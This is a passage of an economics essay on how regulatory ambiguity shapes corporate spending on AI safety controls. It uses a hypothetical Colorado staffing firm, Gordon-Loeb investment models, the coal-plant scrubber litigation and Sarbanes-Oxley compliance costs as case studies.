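# How regulatory ambiguity shapes corporate spending on AI safety and security controls

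## Kinds of regulatory ambiguity and how firms can respond

Companies that build or use AI systems often have to decide how much to spend on safety and security before they know what the law will require. Regulatory ambiguity means that a firm cannot tell whether a rule will apply to it, what the rule requires, or whether anyone will enforce it. Long before AI, power companies, chemical makers, employers and publicly traded firms set budgets under laws that were vague, contested or rarely enforced. Researchers who studied them disagree about how ambiguity affects spending. Some expect firms to hold back, some expect them to buy measures that look good in their records, and some expect them to spend more than the danger warrants.

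In October 2026, a hypothetical staffing company in Denver is working on next year's budget. It ranks job applicants with a language model rented from a large developer, which makes it a deployer, a company that uses an AI system built by others in its own business. It is deciding how much to spend on three controls, which are measures that lower the chance or cost of harm from a system: testing the system for errors and bias, limiting which people and programs can open the applicants' files, and monitoring the rankings once the system is running. Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state has so far issued only draft rules under it. The final rules will come out shortly before the deadline, as Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the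 US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The company therefore has to set its budget without the final rules or a state estimate of what compliance will cost.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Rule uncertainty is doubt about whether a rule will exist, survive or start on time. Colorado repealed and replaced its first AI Act on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*), before ever implementing it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Any firm that had bought controls to fit the 2024 text had prepared for a law that never applied.

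A vague standard is a rule in force whose required level of care is unclear, usually because it rests on a word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The European Union's AI Act, parts of which already apply, has this problem. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and auditors struggle to turn the Act's abstract requirements into tests, while the technical standards that should fill the gap are still missing. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues consider some of this vagueness useful because regulators and firms work out what a requirement should mean by negotiating over it. That may well be true over ten years, but it is little help to a company whose budget is due in a month.

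Scope discretion is a firm's freedom to decide whether a rule covers it. In Colorado, much depends on whether a system has a "material influence" on a decision, and the Chamber wants the state to narrow that test. Suppose a recruiter at the staffing company reads the ranking and then calls whomever she likes. The company is the first to decide whether the ranking materially influenced her, and possibly no one revisits its answer.

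Enforcement uncertainty is doubt about whether a breach will be noticed and punished. Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind the office later and includes no definition or examples of such violations.

Having no rule is different from having an ambiguous one, because the firm knows that no requirement applies. *Security Economics* (Moore, 2024) reports that most critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and water systems, has no advance safety regulation for cybersecurity, though finance and health have some. An operator in an uncovered sector still has to worry about attackers, but it has no compliance requirements to misjudge. If a legislator files a bill, the operator then faces rule uncertainty.

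Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these kinds of ambiguity. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) define regulatory uncertainty broadly as a lack of clarity about the rules or about how officials will apply and enforce them. They conclude from studies of several industries that it makes firms wait and see. That is probably right for research, patents and new products, which most of their evidence covers, but it doesn't apply as neatly to controls. A statistic on delayed investment could count a company that postpones a chatbot, and therefore doesn't yet need to monitor it, together with one that launches the chatbot and postpones the monitoring, which is much worse.

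Theory also suggests that different kinds of ambiguity affect firms differently. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, considers a firm that cares only about its average payoff. If enforcers pursue the worst offenders first, a vaguer standard hurts the firm, because any violation is more likely to be a gross one and the firm gets no offsetting reward for exceeding the standard by a wide margin. Uncertainty about things unrelated to the firm's own effort, such as how many inspectors the agency can afford next year, leaves the firm no worse off as long as the average chance of detection stays the same. Vagueness can even benefit a firm that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. These results concern profits and don't show whether spending rises or falls, since the firm may respond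 to a vaguer standard with slightly more effort or slightly less. The same problem arises with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial controls.

### A yardstick for too little and too much

To say that a firm spends too little or too much, one needs a measure that does not depend on the law. The most influential comes from two professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their firm faces an attack with probability *t*. Without further protection the attack succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability, and costs the firm λ dollars, so the expected loss is *vt*λ. The firm can spend an extra amount *z*, which lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). More money always helps, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

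(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) *t*λ − *z*,

the loss it prevents minus what it pays. It stops at the point where one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of the curves Gordon and Loeb propose, with the simplest numbers put in, makes this easy to compute. Let *E* be the expected loss in millions of dollars before any extra spending. After the firm spends *z* million, the expected loss is *E*/(*z* + 1), so the first million halves it and the second brings it down to a third. Spending plus remaining loss is then lowest at *z* = √*E* − 1. (If *E* is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the firm buys nothing.)

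Suppose the staffing company expects to lose 4 million from lawsuits, departing clients and cleaning up after leaks. Spending 1 million on controls cuts the expected loss to 2 million. A second million would save only another 0.67 million, so the company stops at 1 million.

The system can also harm people outside the company. Applicants it wrongly screens out miss out on jobs, and people whose files leak may lose money to fraud. If their expected losses are another 5 million, the total is 9 million, and the best level of spending for everyone together is √9 − 1, or 2 million.

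| Spending on controls ($ million) | Cost to the firm: spending plus its own expected loss | Expected loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 5.25 |

Raising spending from 1 million to 2 million would save outsiders 0.83 million and leave the company 0.33 million worse off. Economists call 1 million the private optimum and 2 million the social optimum.

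Gaps of this sort are common in security. When attackers took the credit records of 143 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, much of the harm fell on those people, banks and the US government. Moore lists such spillovers among the reasons firms underinvest. He also compares card fraud in the US and Britain. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals, while British banks could often blame the customer's handling of the PIN, and Britain had more fraud per head. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, though two countries are a small sample.

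For AI, the argument is so far mostly theoretical. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to a language model to competing deployers. Its safety-cost curve has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. The developer may underinvest because the fees it collects do not reflect the full value of a safer model. Competition, by contrast, pushes deployers to invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The main version of the model assumes that only deployers pay for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research at the leading AI companies has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to rivals, which also encourages these companies to spend too little.

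The staffing company stops at 1 million even without ambiguity, when it knows that no law is coming. Ambiguity affects its spending through its guess about what it will have to pay. If a law were sure to charge it for outsiders' losses, it would count the full 9 million and spend 2 million. If it gives that law even odds, it counts its own 4 million plus half of the outsiders' 5 million, or 6.5 million, and spends about 1.55 million. Uncertainty about the law therefore raises spending compared with having no law and lowers it compared with having a certain one. Many disagreements about whether uncertainty "reduces" safety spending arise because writers are making different comparisons.

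Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of curves they study, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, about 37%, of the expected loss. It is usually well below that (in the example, 25% of the firm's own loss and 22% of everyone's). Practitioners have turned this cap into a rule of thumb, which is risky for two reasons. First, a company that applies it only to its own expected loss of 4 million gets a cap of 1.47 million, which rules out the 2 million that would be best for everyone. Second, the cap depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb concede that real controls often can't be bought in small increments. If the only access system that worked cost 3 million and removed nearly all of a 4 million expected loss, the company should buy it, even at 75% of the expected loss. Moore points out that the curves were picked for mathematical convenience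 and that the model was never meant to set actual budgets.

Two more limits matter for AI. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, and so does Tsoy, so neither model can be used to work out how much the developer of a very dangerous system ought to spend. The original model also covers a single moment, so it cannot address when to invest, as Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) note in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. It therefore leaves out the option to wait, meaning the value of postponing an unrecoverable cost until more is known, which is central to the history of American power plants and their pollution controls.

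### Three ways to respond

A firm underinvests in controls when spending one more dollar on them would prevent more than a dollar of total harm to everyone affected. The staffing company is underinvesting when it spends $1 million. Ambiguity gives it more ways to underinvest, because it can wait for the final rules, decide that its ranking tool has no material influence, or bet that the attorney general will pursue bigger targets.

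Token compliance, also called checkbox compliance, is buying or adopting something that signals compliance but does little to reduce harm. For example, a company might write an AI policy, appoint a committee and file an impact assessment while its system's rankings stay exactly the same. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this kind of work and found widespread worry about token compliance. It can happen without cynicism. Practitioners described evaluations shrinking into "check-the-box" exercises because they had too little time and too few staff. Sociologists studying American hiring law first worked out why vague laws in particular might encourage token compliance. Token compliance also undermines the calculation above, which assumes that money spent on controls lowers the risk. If a company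 spends 2 million but half goes to paperwork that changes nothing, it gets only the protection that the other 1 million provides.

The same review also contains contrary evidence. Staff use existing and expected regulation to win money for safety work, and the prospect of a law can lead a company to create roles and review procedures before anyone enforces it. However, most of the studies rely on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they show what practitioners believe increases safety budgets but not the size of the increase.

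Defensive overinvestment is spending more on controls than is socially worthwhile in order to lower the risk of being found in breach. In the table, the third million spent is defensive overinvestment because it prevents only 0.75 million of harm to everyone combined. A cautious legal department might still want to spend it if the penalty for falling short looks large enough.

Spending more than the law turns out to require is different from spending more than is socially optimal, though people often confuse the two. Suppose the social optimum is to spend $2 million on controls, and Colorado's final rules require controls that cost $1 million. A company that had already spent $2 million has exceeded the legal requirement by $1 million but spent the socially optimal amount. If the rules instead require $3 million of controls, a company that does only what the law requires still spends $1 million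 more than is socially optimal. When businesses complain of having spent more than they needed to, they usually mean more than the law required, which they can look up. Whether the money was wasted depends on how much harm it prevented, which is much harder to find out.

### Why the spending is hard to measure

Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI safety, and many could not produce the figure if asked. At the staffing company, an engineer on the product team tests the rankings, a lawyer reads the draft rules, and the access system protects the payroll along with the applicants' files, so it is hard to say how much of this spending counts as safety. Deng and colleagues report that people responsible for such work must often fit it into the timelines and budgets of product or model teams, so its cost may never be recorded separately. Gordon and Loeb remark in a footnote that security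 spending resembles long-term investment but that firms book an inordinate share of it as ordinary running costs. Research budgets may not isolate safety spending either, since Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that they may contain compliance costs. Any published figure is also more likely to be a total, whereas the *z* in the model is extra spending on top of whatever protection a firm already has.

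The benefits are even harder to measure. Nobody can observe a firm's level of security directly, so researchers estimate it from signs such as open network ports or the controls a firm has adopted. Simple comparisons are misleading because firms that spend more on security often suffer more attacks, partly since valuable targets attract both more security spending and more attackers. Moore cites one study in which firms with more countermeasures had fewer incidents after adjusting for industry and the timing of the spending. Very few studies measure financial losses, which companies prefer not to disclose. A real company or regulator would therefore have to guess the 4 million and 5 million figures in the example.

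Regulators cannot require a given amount of security the way they can limit the tons of a pollutant, so they regulate effort. They require controls, mostly procedures, in the hope that safety follows. A company can fully comply and still have bought very little protection.

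## Power plants that waited for the courts before buying pollution controls

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages people's lungs and contributes to acid rain. A power plant can cut these emissions by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. Scrubbers are expensive to build but cheap to run, and an owner who turns out not to need one can't get the money back. The plant can also burn coal with less sulphur, which requires little new equipment but raises running costs. Plants usually buy coal on one-year contracts, so they can soon switch back.

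Since the 1990s, American coal plants have needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, and they can trade these permits. In May 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule. From January 2010, the rule would require plants in much of the eastern United States to hand in two permits per ton instead of one. Permits dated 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton each. Plants therefore had a reason to cut emissions early and save their permits, and permit prices rose at once.

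Most of the lawsuits that followed attacked the rule as a whole, but one group of challengers argued that Florida, Texas and Minnesota, on the edge of the region, should be left out because their pollution had little effect on the air in other states. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, an early draft of the main study of this episode, describes these challengers as the three states. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, instead lists them in *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008) as one municipality and electric utilities operating in those states. Some of the companies facing the uncertainty had therefore helped to create it.

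In July 2008 the court found "more than several fatal flaws" in the rule and struck all of it down. In December it let the rule take effect after all while the EPA wrote a replacement. Florida and Texas had to comply, but Minnesota did not. For three and a half years, every plant in the region had some reason to doubt the rule, and plants in these three states had an additional reason.

### The option to wait

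Suppose a plant can install a scrubber now for $100 million and get $10 million in early benefits, such as permits it can save or sell, for a net cost of $90 million. If the owner waits for the court and the rule stands, the scrubber will cost $120 million. Operating without one under the rule would cost $200 million in permits and cleaner coal. If the court throws the rule out, a plant without a scrubber pays nothing.

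| Choice | Cost if the rule stands ($ million) | Cost if it falls | Expected cost at a 60% chance that it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Never install | 200 | 0 | 120 |
| Wait, and install only if the rule stands | 120 | 0 | 72 |

An owner choosing between installing now and never installing should install if the chance that the rule stands is above 45%, because 45% of 200 million is 90 million. An owner who can wait should install now only if that chance is above 75%, because 75% of 120 million is 90 million. At 60%, the owner does best to wait, because waiting has an expected cost of 72 million, compared with 90 million for installing now. The option to wait is therefore worth 18 million.

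Faced with even odds of a law, the staffing company in Denver spent somewhat more than it would have with no law. The plant can't adjust its spending that way, because it can't buy half a scrubber. Even if the rule has a 60% chance of standing, the plant does what it would do this year with no rule.

Waiting can be the right decision for the owner and still be underinvestment once harm to others is counted. Suppose pollution during the wait does 30 million of harm to people downwind. The total expected cost of waiting is then 102 million, against 90 million for installing now. With that harm included, installing now is better whenever the chance exceeds 50%, but the owner waits until it reaches 75%.

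### What the plants did

Dorsey's draft uses difference-in-differences to compare how emissions changed after 2005 at 81 coal units (a unit is roughly one boiler) in Florida, Texas and Minnesota, 880 units elsewhere in the region and 200 units outside it. Comparing changes removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend that affected them all equally. The method works only if the groups' emissions would otherwise have changed in parallel. Their emissions had been nearly flat in the four years before the rule, which gives some support to that assumption.

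The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants less likely to have to comply bought fewer scrubbers and similarly expensive equipment, and cut pollution by 13% less on average. Many of them installed such equipment after the court upheld the rule. Dorsey estimates that the delay added $124 million to the cost of compliance.

According to the draft, among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to add one by 2009. Their owners relied more on permits and low-sulphur coal. The sulphur content of their coal fell during the lawsuit and rose again after the ruling, but this evidence is weaker than the rest and loses statistical significance when Dorsey compares each plant only with itself. In 2010, units in Texas and Florida became more likely than others in the region to add a scrubber. Scrubbers take one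 to two years to install, so the timing fits decisions made just after the ruling. None of Minnesota's nine remaining units without scrubbers added one in 2010 or 2011.

Dorsey also found little sign that plants in the three states, where the rule might not apply, cut emissions more while the case was pending than plants the rule was never going to cover. This is close to what the example implies.

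These plants may have cut less because they had less left to cut. They were newer and cleaner, and about 40% of the units already had scrubbers, compared with 15% elsewhere in the region. Dorsey matched them with units of similar age and emissions in the other covered states, and a gap remained. Companies willing to sue over a rule may also be the ones least willing to spend money on it, a more serious concern given who the challengers were. Dorsey therefore looked only at companies that ran plants both in the three states and elsewhere in the region, and found that they cut less where the rule was in doubt. That sample was small, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant in another check limited to states with similar politics. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but the 13% estimate is less certain.

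The effect was also only about a third as large at plants where state regulators set prices. These plants can often charge customers for new equipment and earn a return on it, so they lose less if a scrubber turns out to be unnecessary. The difference would be harder to explain if owners had held back for some unrelated reason, such as a dislike of environmental rules.

The $124 million needs careful interpretation. An owner who waited at 60% and then saw the rule upheld paid 120 instead of 90, which looks like a mistake only in hindsight. Waiting turned out well in Minnesota, where plants avoided buying scrubbers for a rule that never applied to them. The 13% also doesn't translate directly into damage to health, because permits were limited nationally. A plant in Texas that emitted an extra ton used up a permit that it or another plant could have used later. The delay changed where and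 when the pollution occurred, and Dorsey does not estimate the total harm.

### Uncertainty or a weaker rule

Plants in the three states faced more uncertainty than the others, but they were also less likely to have to comply. On average they were preparing for a weaker rule, so they would have had reason to spend less even if they couldn't wait. Their later rush to install scrubbers suggests that many were waiting, but the 13% combines the effect of waiting with the effect of expecting a weaker rule.

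Isolating the effect of uncertainty requires keeping the expected rule the same and changing only how uncertain it is. *When Do Firms Invest Green?* (Dolls, Link and colleagues, 2026) did this in a February 2026 survey of 830 German manufacturers. Each firm judged five hypothetical projects that would reduce its carbon emissions. The researchers randomly varied the expected carbon price, from €50 to €200 per ton, and the range around it, from no uncertainty to plus or minus 100%. Firms were about as willing to invest when the expected price was €175 but could turn out anywhere between zero and €350 as when the price was guaranteed to be €50.

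That is a large effect for uncertainty alone. But the projects were hypothetical, and a manager who dislikes risk might give the same answers without thinking about the option to wait. Dolls and colleagues also found that firms that regarded climate policy as credible were much more willing to invest. The researchers could not assign credibility at random, so those firms may have differed in other ways.

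### Why an earlier answer could have meant more pollution

A study of a later rule found that a faster court would have meant dirtier air. In 2012 the EPA finalised the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which required coal plants to reduce emissions of mercury, arsenic and other poisons, in practice by 2016. Several states sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

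In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) inferred plant owners' beliefs from their behavior. They compared plants under the federal rule with similar plants under state standards, which owners had little reason to doubt. If plants under the federal rule were slower to close or buy controls, their owners presumably doubted that the rule would last. The researchers estimated that owners put the chance of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 74% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and then at nearly 100% in 2015. The 43% estimate is rough, with a standard error of 18 percentage points.

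The researchers then simulated what would have happened if owners had learned in 2012, instead of 2016, whether the government would enforce the rule, keeping the average chance of enforcement at 79%. Knowing early raised the owners' expected profits by $1.39 billion. It also raised sulphur dioxide pollution by 6.6%, at a cost of between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. Society might therefore have gained or lost overall, not counting the effects on electricity customers. The expected number of plants buying controls fell slightly, from 13.8 to 13.0.

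The reason is that owners could also close a plant, which is irreversible too and ends its pollution. Cheap natural gas had cut the profits of coal plants, and many were close to shutting down. In an example adapted from Gowrisankaran and colleagues, an owner expects $50 million in future profits from a plant but faces a 50% chance of having to buy a $200 million control. If the owner has to decide before the court rules, it expects to lose $50 million by staying open, so it closes the plant. If the court rules first, the owner closes the plant only if the rule is upheld. Otherwise the plant stays open and keeps polluting without the control.

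The result is reversed for a plant that expects $150 million in profits. Before a ruling, it expects to come out $50 million ahead, so it stays open, but an early ruling would have a 50% chance of closing it. The effect of an early ruling therefore depends on how many plants are near closing. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that an early ruling would have reduced pollution if closures had been unlikely.

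An expected strict rule can also increase harm before it takes effect. In February 2016 the Supreme Court unexpectedly halted the Clean Power Plan, an EPA rule meant to reduce carbon emissions from power plants. McKinley (2025), in *Short Circuited*, found that coal plants' carbon dioxide emissions then fell by 7.7% relative to those of gas plants, which the rule largely exempted. McKinley argues that owners had been running their coal plants harder to get what value they could from them before the rule made them worthless, and had less reason to do so once the rule looked less likely. Coal was already losing ground to gas in those years, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Dorsey's, but the incentive is plausible.

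### Companies that invested anyway

Some firms invest despite the uncertainty. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that made up 80% of the German power industry when the European Union's carbon trading scheme left future costs unclear. These companies did not necessarily postpone their investments. The researchers found that companies invested to secure resources that would help them compete, to use resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from society. *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary credited to the journal's publisher, explains the business motives as benefits from investing before slower competitors and synergies with a company's other investments.

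In the scrubber example, the business motives make the early benefits larger. If those benefits are worth more than 28 million instead of 10 million, installing now costs less than 72 million and is cheaper than waiting, even at 60%. The German companies may have had more to gain from starting early than the Texas plants did.

Social pressure is harder to interpret, because a company under pressure might choose whatever looks best to outsiders. Hoffmann and colleagues found that investments made under social pressure could also serve the business, so they need not be for show. Their case study can establish that companies invested without waiting and why, but not how much more they would have invested under settled rules. Their finding is compatible with Dorsey's result, which is an average and allows for some owners who didn't wait.

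Moving early carries a risk. The steelmaker Salzgitter and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials had put billions into cleaner production by early 2026. Their share prices fell sharply when politicians then began to question the carbon trading scheme, according to the Wuppertal Institute's *EU ETS The Price of Uncertainty*.

### Which AI controls are like scrubbers

An AI control resembles a scrubber if most of its cost is upfront and the company can't recover it when the law changes. Redesigning a product usually fits this description. The staffing company might spend months rebuilding its ranking tool so that a recruiter has to review every rejection, and it couldn't sell that engineering work to anyone. Secure infrastructure is similar. A company that trains its own models might rebuild its data centres so that thieves can't copy the models' weights, the numbers that training produces.

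Other controls are more like low-sulphur coal, because a company can drop them within weeks. Examples include a written policy for recruiters, a filter on a model's output and a subscription to a monitoring service. If AI companies respond to legal doubt as the coal plants did, they will buy more of these controls and put off redesign and secure infrastructure. A survey could miss this change if it only recorded whether companies had AI controls.

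Reversible controls can be more than token compliance. Low-sulphur coal reduces emissions, and a good AI filter may prevent a lot of harm. But anyone can test the sulphur in a load of coal, and monitors at American power plants record emissions hour by hour. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how many applicants are wrongly screened out of jobs, so an AI company could replace a strong control with a weak one and outsiders might never notice.

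The coal plants also had to pay for their pollution while they waited, since every ton required a permit. This gave them a reason to take temporary measures. The staffing company pays nothing for most of the harm it does to applicants unless they sue, so it has less reason to take even those.

In another respect the AI company has more reason to act than a power plant, because limiting access to applicants' files also protects the company from lawsuits and lost clients, while a scrubber mostly benefits people downwind. In the earlier example, the staffing company's first $1 million of controls paid for itself without any law. Legal uncertainty gives the company a reason to postpone only the second million, so Colorado's unfinished rules would be a poor excuse for having no access limits at all.

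The cost of acting later could also rise or fall. Monitoring software may well get cheaper. If the control in the scrubber example cost 80 million later instead of 120 million, the company would wait even if it were certain the rule would stand, because acting now would cost 90 million. Redesign may get more expensive once other products depend on the system. If the later cost were 180 million and the rule had a 60% chance of standing, the expected cost of waiting would be 108 million, and the company should act now. When governments postpone AI obligations, as they have in Europe and Colorado, companies get more time to wait for cheaper tools but also more time to build on systems they will later have to change.

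Withdrawing an AI product, or never launching it, is the closest equivalent to shutting down a coal plant. A company might drop a barely profitable chatbot because of legal doubt, and might bring it back after a clear statement that no rule was coming. A company is unlikely to withdraw a very profitable product, so the main question is whether it buys the controls. Early clarity is more likely to reduce harm in that case, at least if it confirms a strict rule.

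Waiting is also riskier when a single failure can do lasting damage. The plants in Texas and Florida could install scrubbers after the ruling and cut their emissions from then on. If thieves copy a model's weights while its developer is waiting for a law, improving security later won't get the copies back.

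## Sarbanes-Oxley and overspending on internal controls

In 2002, Congress responded to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. American public companies had less room to wait than the coal plants, which could postpone buying scrubbers while the courts decided. Larger companies had to comply from late 2004, and they were mainly unsure how much the Act required. Most of the finance managers who answered early surveys thought complying cost more than it was worth.

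Section 404 of the Act concerns internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, a company might require two signatures for a large payment, or compare its books with its bank statements every month. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls each year and publish their conclusion, and Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to report on the controls too.

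The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rules. In *Management's Reports on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, the SEC (2003) defined internal control as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are reliable. Some commenters had asked for more precise guidance, but the SEC listed no particular controls and prescribed no method for evaluating them. It did bar managers from calling their controls effective if they had found a "material weakness", roughly a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts.

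The auditors got much more detailed instructions. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them, and in March 2004 the board issued Auditing Standard No. 2, or AS2. Palmrose (2010), in *Balancing the Costs and Benefits of Auditing and Financial Reporting Regulation Post-SOX*, calls it "very prescriptive." Palmrose, an accounting professor, was a deputy chief accountant at the SEC from 2006 to 2008. AS2 specified, among other things, how auditors should walk through a company's processes and how many of its locations they should visit. It also limited how far they could rely on earlier audits or other people's work.

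Managers had no guidance of their own, so they turned to AS2 and adopted its list of warning signs for auditors. Many auditors believed that AS2 required them to give an opinion on how managers had carried out their own assessments, so they ended up directing that work. The PCAOB did not publicly correct this misunderstanding until June 2006, after companies had completed two annual rounds of assessments. Asked that month why the board wanted to revise AS2, a staff member joked that it was "to keep it from collapsing under its own weight."

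Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore an imperfect example of a vague standard, because managers who didn't know what counted as enough followed a detailed standard written for someone else.

### The forecast and the first bills

The SEC estimated in 2003 that section 404(a) would cost $91,000 per company per year. It expected companies to keep costs low because they could design their own controls. The estimate left out the cost of the auditor's work, which many commenters had warned might be high.

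Companies also underestimated the cost. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance managers, surveyed its members repeatedly. According to FERF, the association's research foundation, the average estimate rose from $1.93 million in January 2004 to $3.14 million that July. By March 2005, after the first audits, the average had reached $4.36 million. Accounting Today breaks this down into $1.34 million in internal costs, $1.72 million for consultants, software and other vendors, and $1.30 million in extra auditor fees.

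That total is 48 times the SEC's estimate, but the comparison is unfair because the 217 companies in FEI's survey had average revenues of $5 billion, while the SEC averaged over more than 13,000 companies, many of them tiny. A better test is what small companies later paid to comply with section 404(a) alone. *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (SEC staff, 2009) reports a median of $162,000 and a mean of $336,000. The typical small company therefore paid less than twice the SEC's original estimate. But that estimate was a very poor guide to what companies would spend once an auditor also had to approve their controls.

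### What changed in 2007

In 2007 the SEC gave managers their own guidance, which encouraged them to concentrate on the controls most likely to prevent a serious error. The PCAOB replaced AS2 with Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS5), which allowed auditors to use more judgment, test less at smaller companies and rely more on work others had already done.

The SEC's staff surveyed companies in December 2008 and January 2009 and received 3,138 responses. Among companies subject to both parts of section 404, the mean compliance cost fell 19%, from $2.87 million before the reforms to $2.33 million after them. The median fell from $1.19 million to $1.04 million. The figures are rough because many companies had never tracked the hours their employees spent on section 404. The staff valued each reported hour at $121, roughly the hourly cost of a junior accountant.

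Some of the fall would have happened without the reforms. *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (PLANSPONSOR, 2006) reports that the average in FEI's surveys had already dropped to $3.8 million in the second year. FEI put it at $2.9 million in the third, when AS2 was still in force. The mix of companies changed between surveys, but a fall of about a third before the reforms suggests that companies were learning. Auditor fees, however, barely changed in the third year.

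Companies complying for the first time had no experience of their own, so their costs help separate the effect of learning from that of the new standard. The SEC's staff found no significant fall in these companies' total costs. They also cite the accounting researchers Kinney and Shepardson, who found that first-time companies' audit fees rose by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006, but only 54% in 2007, under AS5. Auditors had also gained experience by 2007, but the increase shrank much more that year than in earlier years. AS5 probably accounts for much of the reduction in audit costs, but its effects on companies' internal spending are less clear.

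### Companies on either side of the threshold

So much else changed after Enron that comparing costs before and after the law can't isolate the effect of section 404. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) instead compares American companies just above and just below a public float of $75 million. Public float is the market value of shares held by outside investors, and companies below the threshold could delay compliance. A company with a float of $80 million should resemble one with a float of $70 million in most other ways, so differences between them can be attributed to the law.

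Iliev found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which was one of its aims, but that compliance was costly and, on net, reduced the market value of small companies. *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley*, a Sequence Inc. blog post on an earlier version of the research, reports that audit fees effectively doubled.

The fall in market value is useful evidence because share prices should reflect the benefits shareholders expect as well as the costs. It suggests that the costs to small companies' shareholders exceeded the benefits to them. It can't quite establish defensive overinvestment, since honest accounts also help lenders, employees and people deciding whether to trust the stock market. The result also can't be extended to large companies, which can spread the fixed costs of compliance over much more business. Companies that expected compliance to be especially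 expensive had a reason to keep their float below $75 million, which could distort the comparison.

### Why a vague limit can make a firm too careful

A company might rationally do more than a vague law is likely to require. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, works out when this happens.

Their firm chooses how much risk to take, *x*. For instance, a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighboring fields takes more risk if it runs more trains or spends less on catching sparks. The firm gains *B*(*x*) and other people lose *L*(*x*). The best level of risk for everyone together, *x*\*, is where a little more risk would gain the firm exactly what it would cost others:

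*B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*).

A court then sets a legal limit. If the firm has exceeded it, the firm pays for all the harm, and otherwise it pays nothing. A firm that knows the limit will be *x*\* chooses exactly *x*\*. If it knows only the range in which the limit might fall, it has to consider *F*(*x*), the chance that the limit will turn out to be below *x* and the firm will be liable. Its expected payoff is

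*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

Taking slightly more risk changes this payoff at the rate

*B*′(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*).

At *x*\*, *B*′ can be replaced with *L*′, which leaves

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

The *L*′ term is an escape effect. The firm may never be held liable, leaving other people to bear the extra harm, which encourages it to take more risk. The *F*′ term is a margin effect. Taking slightly more risk makes the firm more likely to have to pay for the whole harm, which encourages it to keep a safety margin. If the margin effect is larger, the expression is negative and the firm is more careful than it should be. The firm in this model cares only about its average payoff, so its caution doesn't come from risk aversion.

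Suppose *L*(*x*) = *x*²/4 and *B*(*x*) = 20*x* − *x*²/4. Then *L*′(*x*) = *x*/2 and *B*′(*x*) = 20 − *x*/2. These are equal at *x*\* = 20, where the harm is 100 and another unit of risk would add about 10 more.

If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 15 to 25, a firm at 20 has a 50% chance of being liable, and each extra unit of risk raises that chance by 10 percentage points. The margin effect (0.1 × 100 = 10) is larger than the escape effect (0.5 × 10 = 5), so the firm reduces its risk. Its payoff is highest at a risk of about 18.1, where 3*x*² − 10*x* − 800 = 0.

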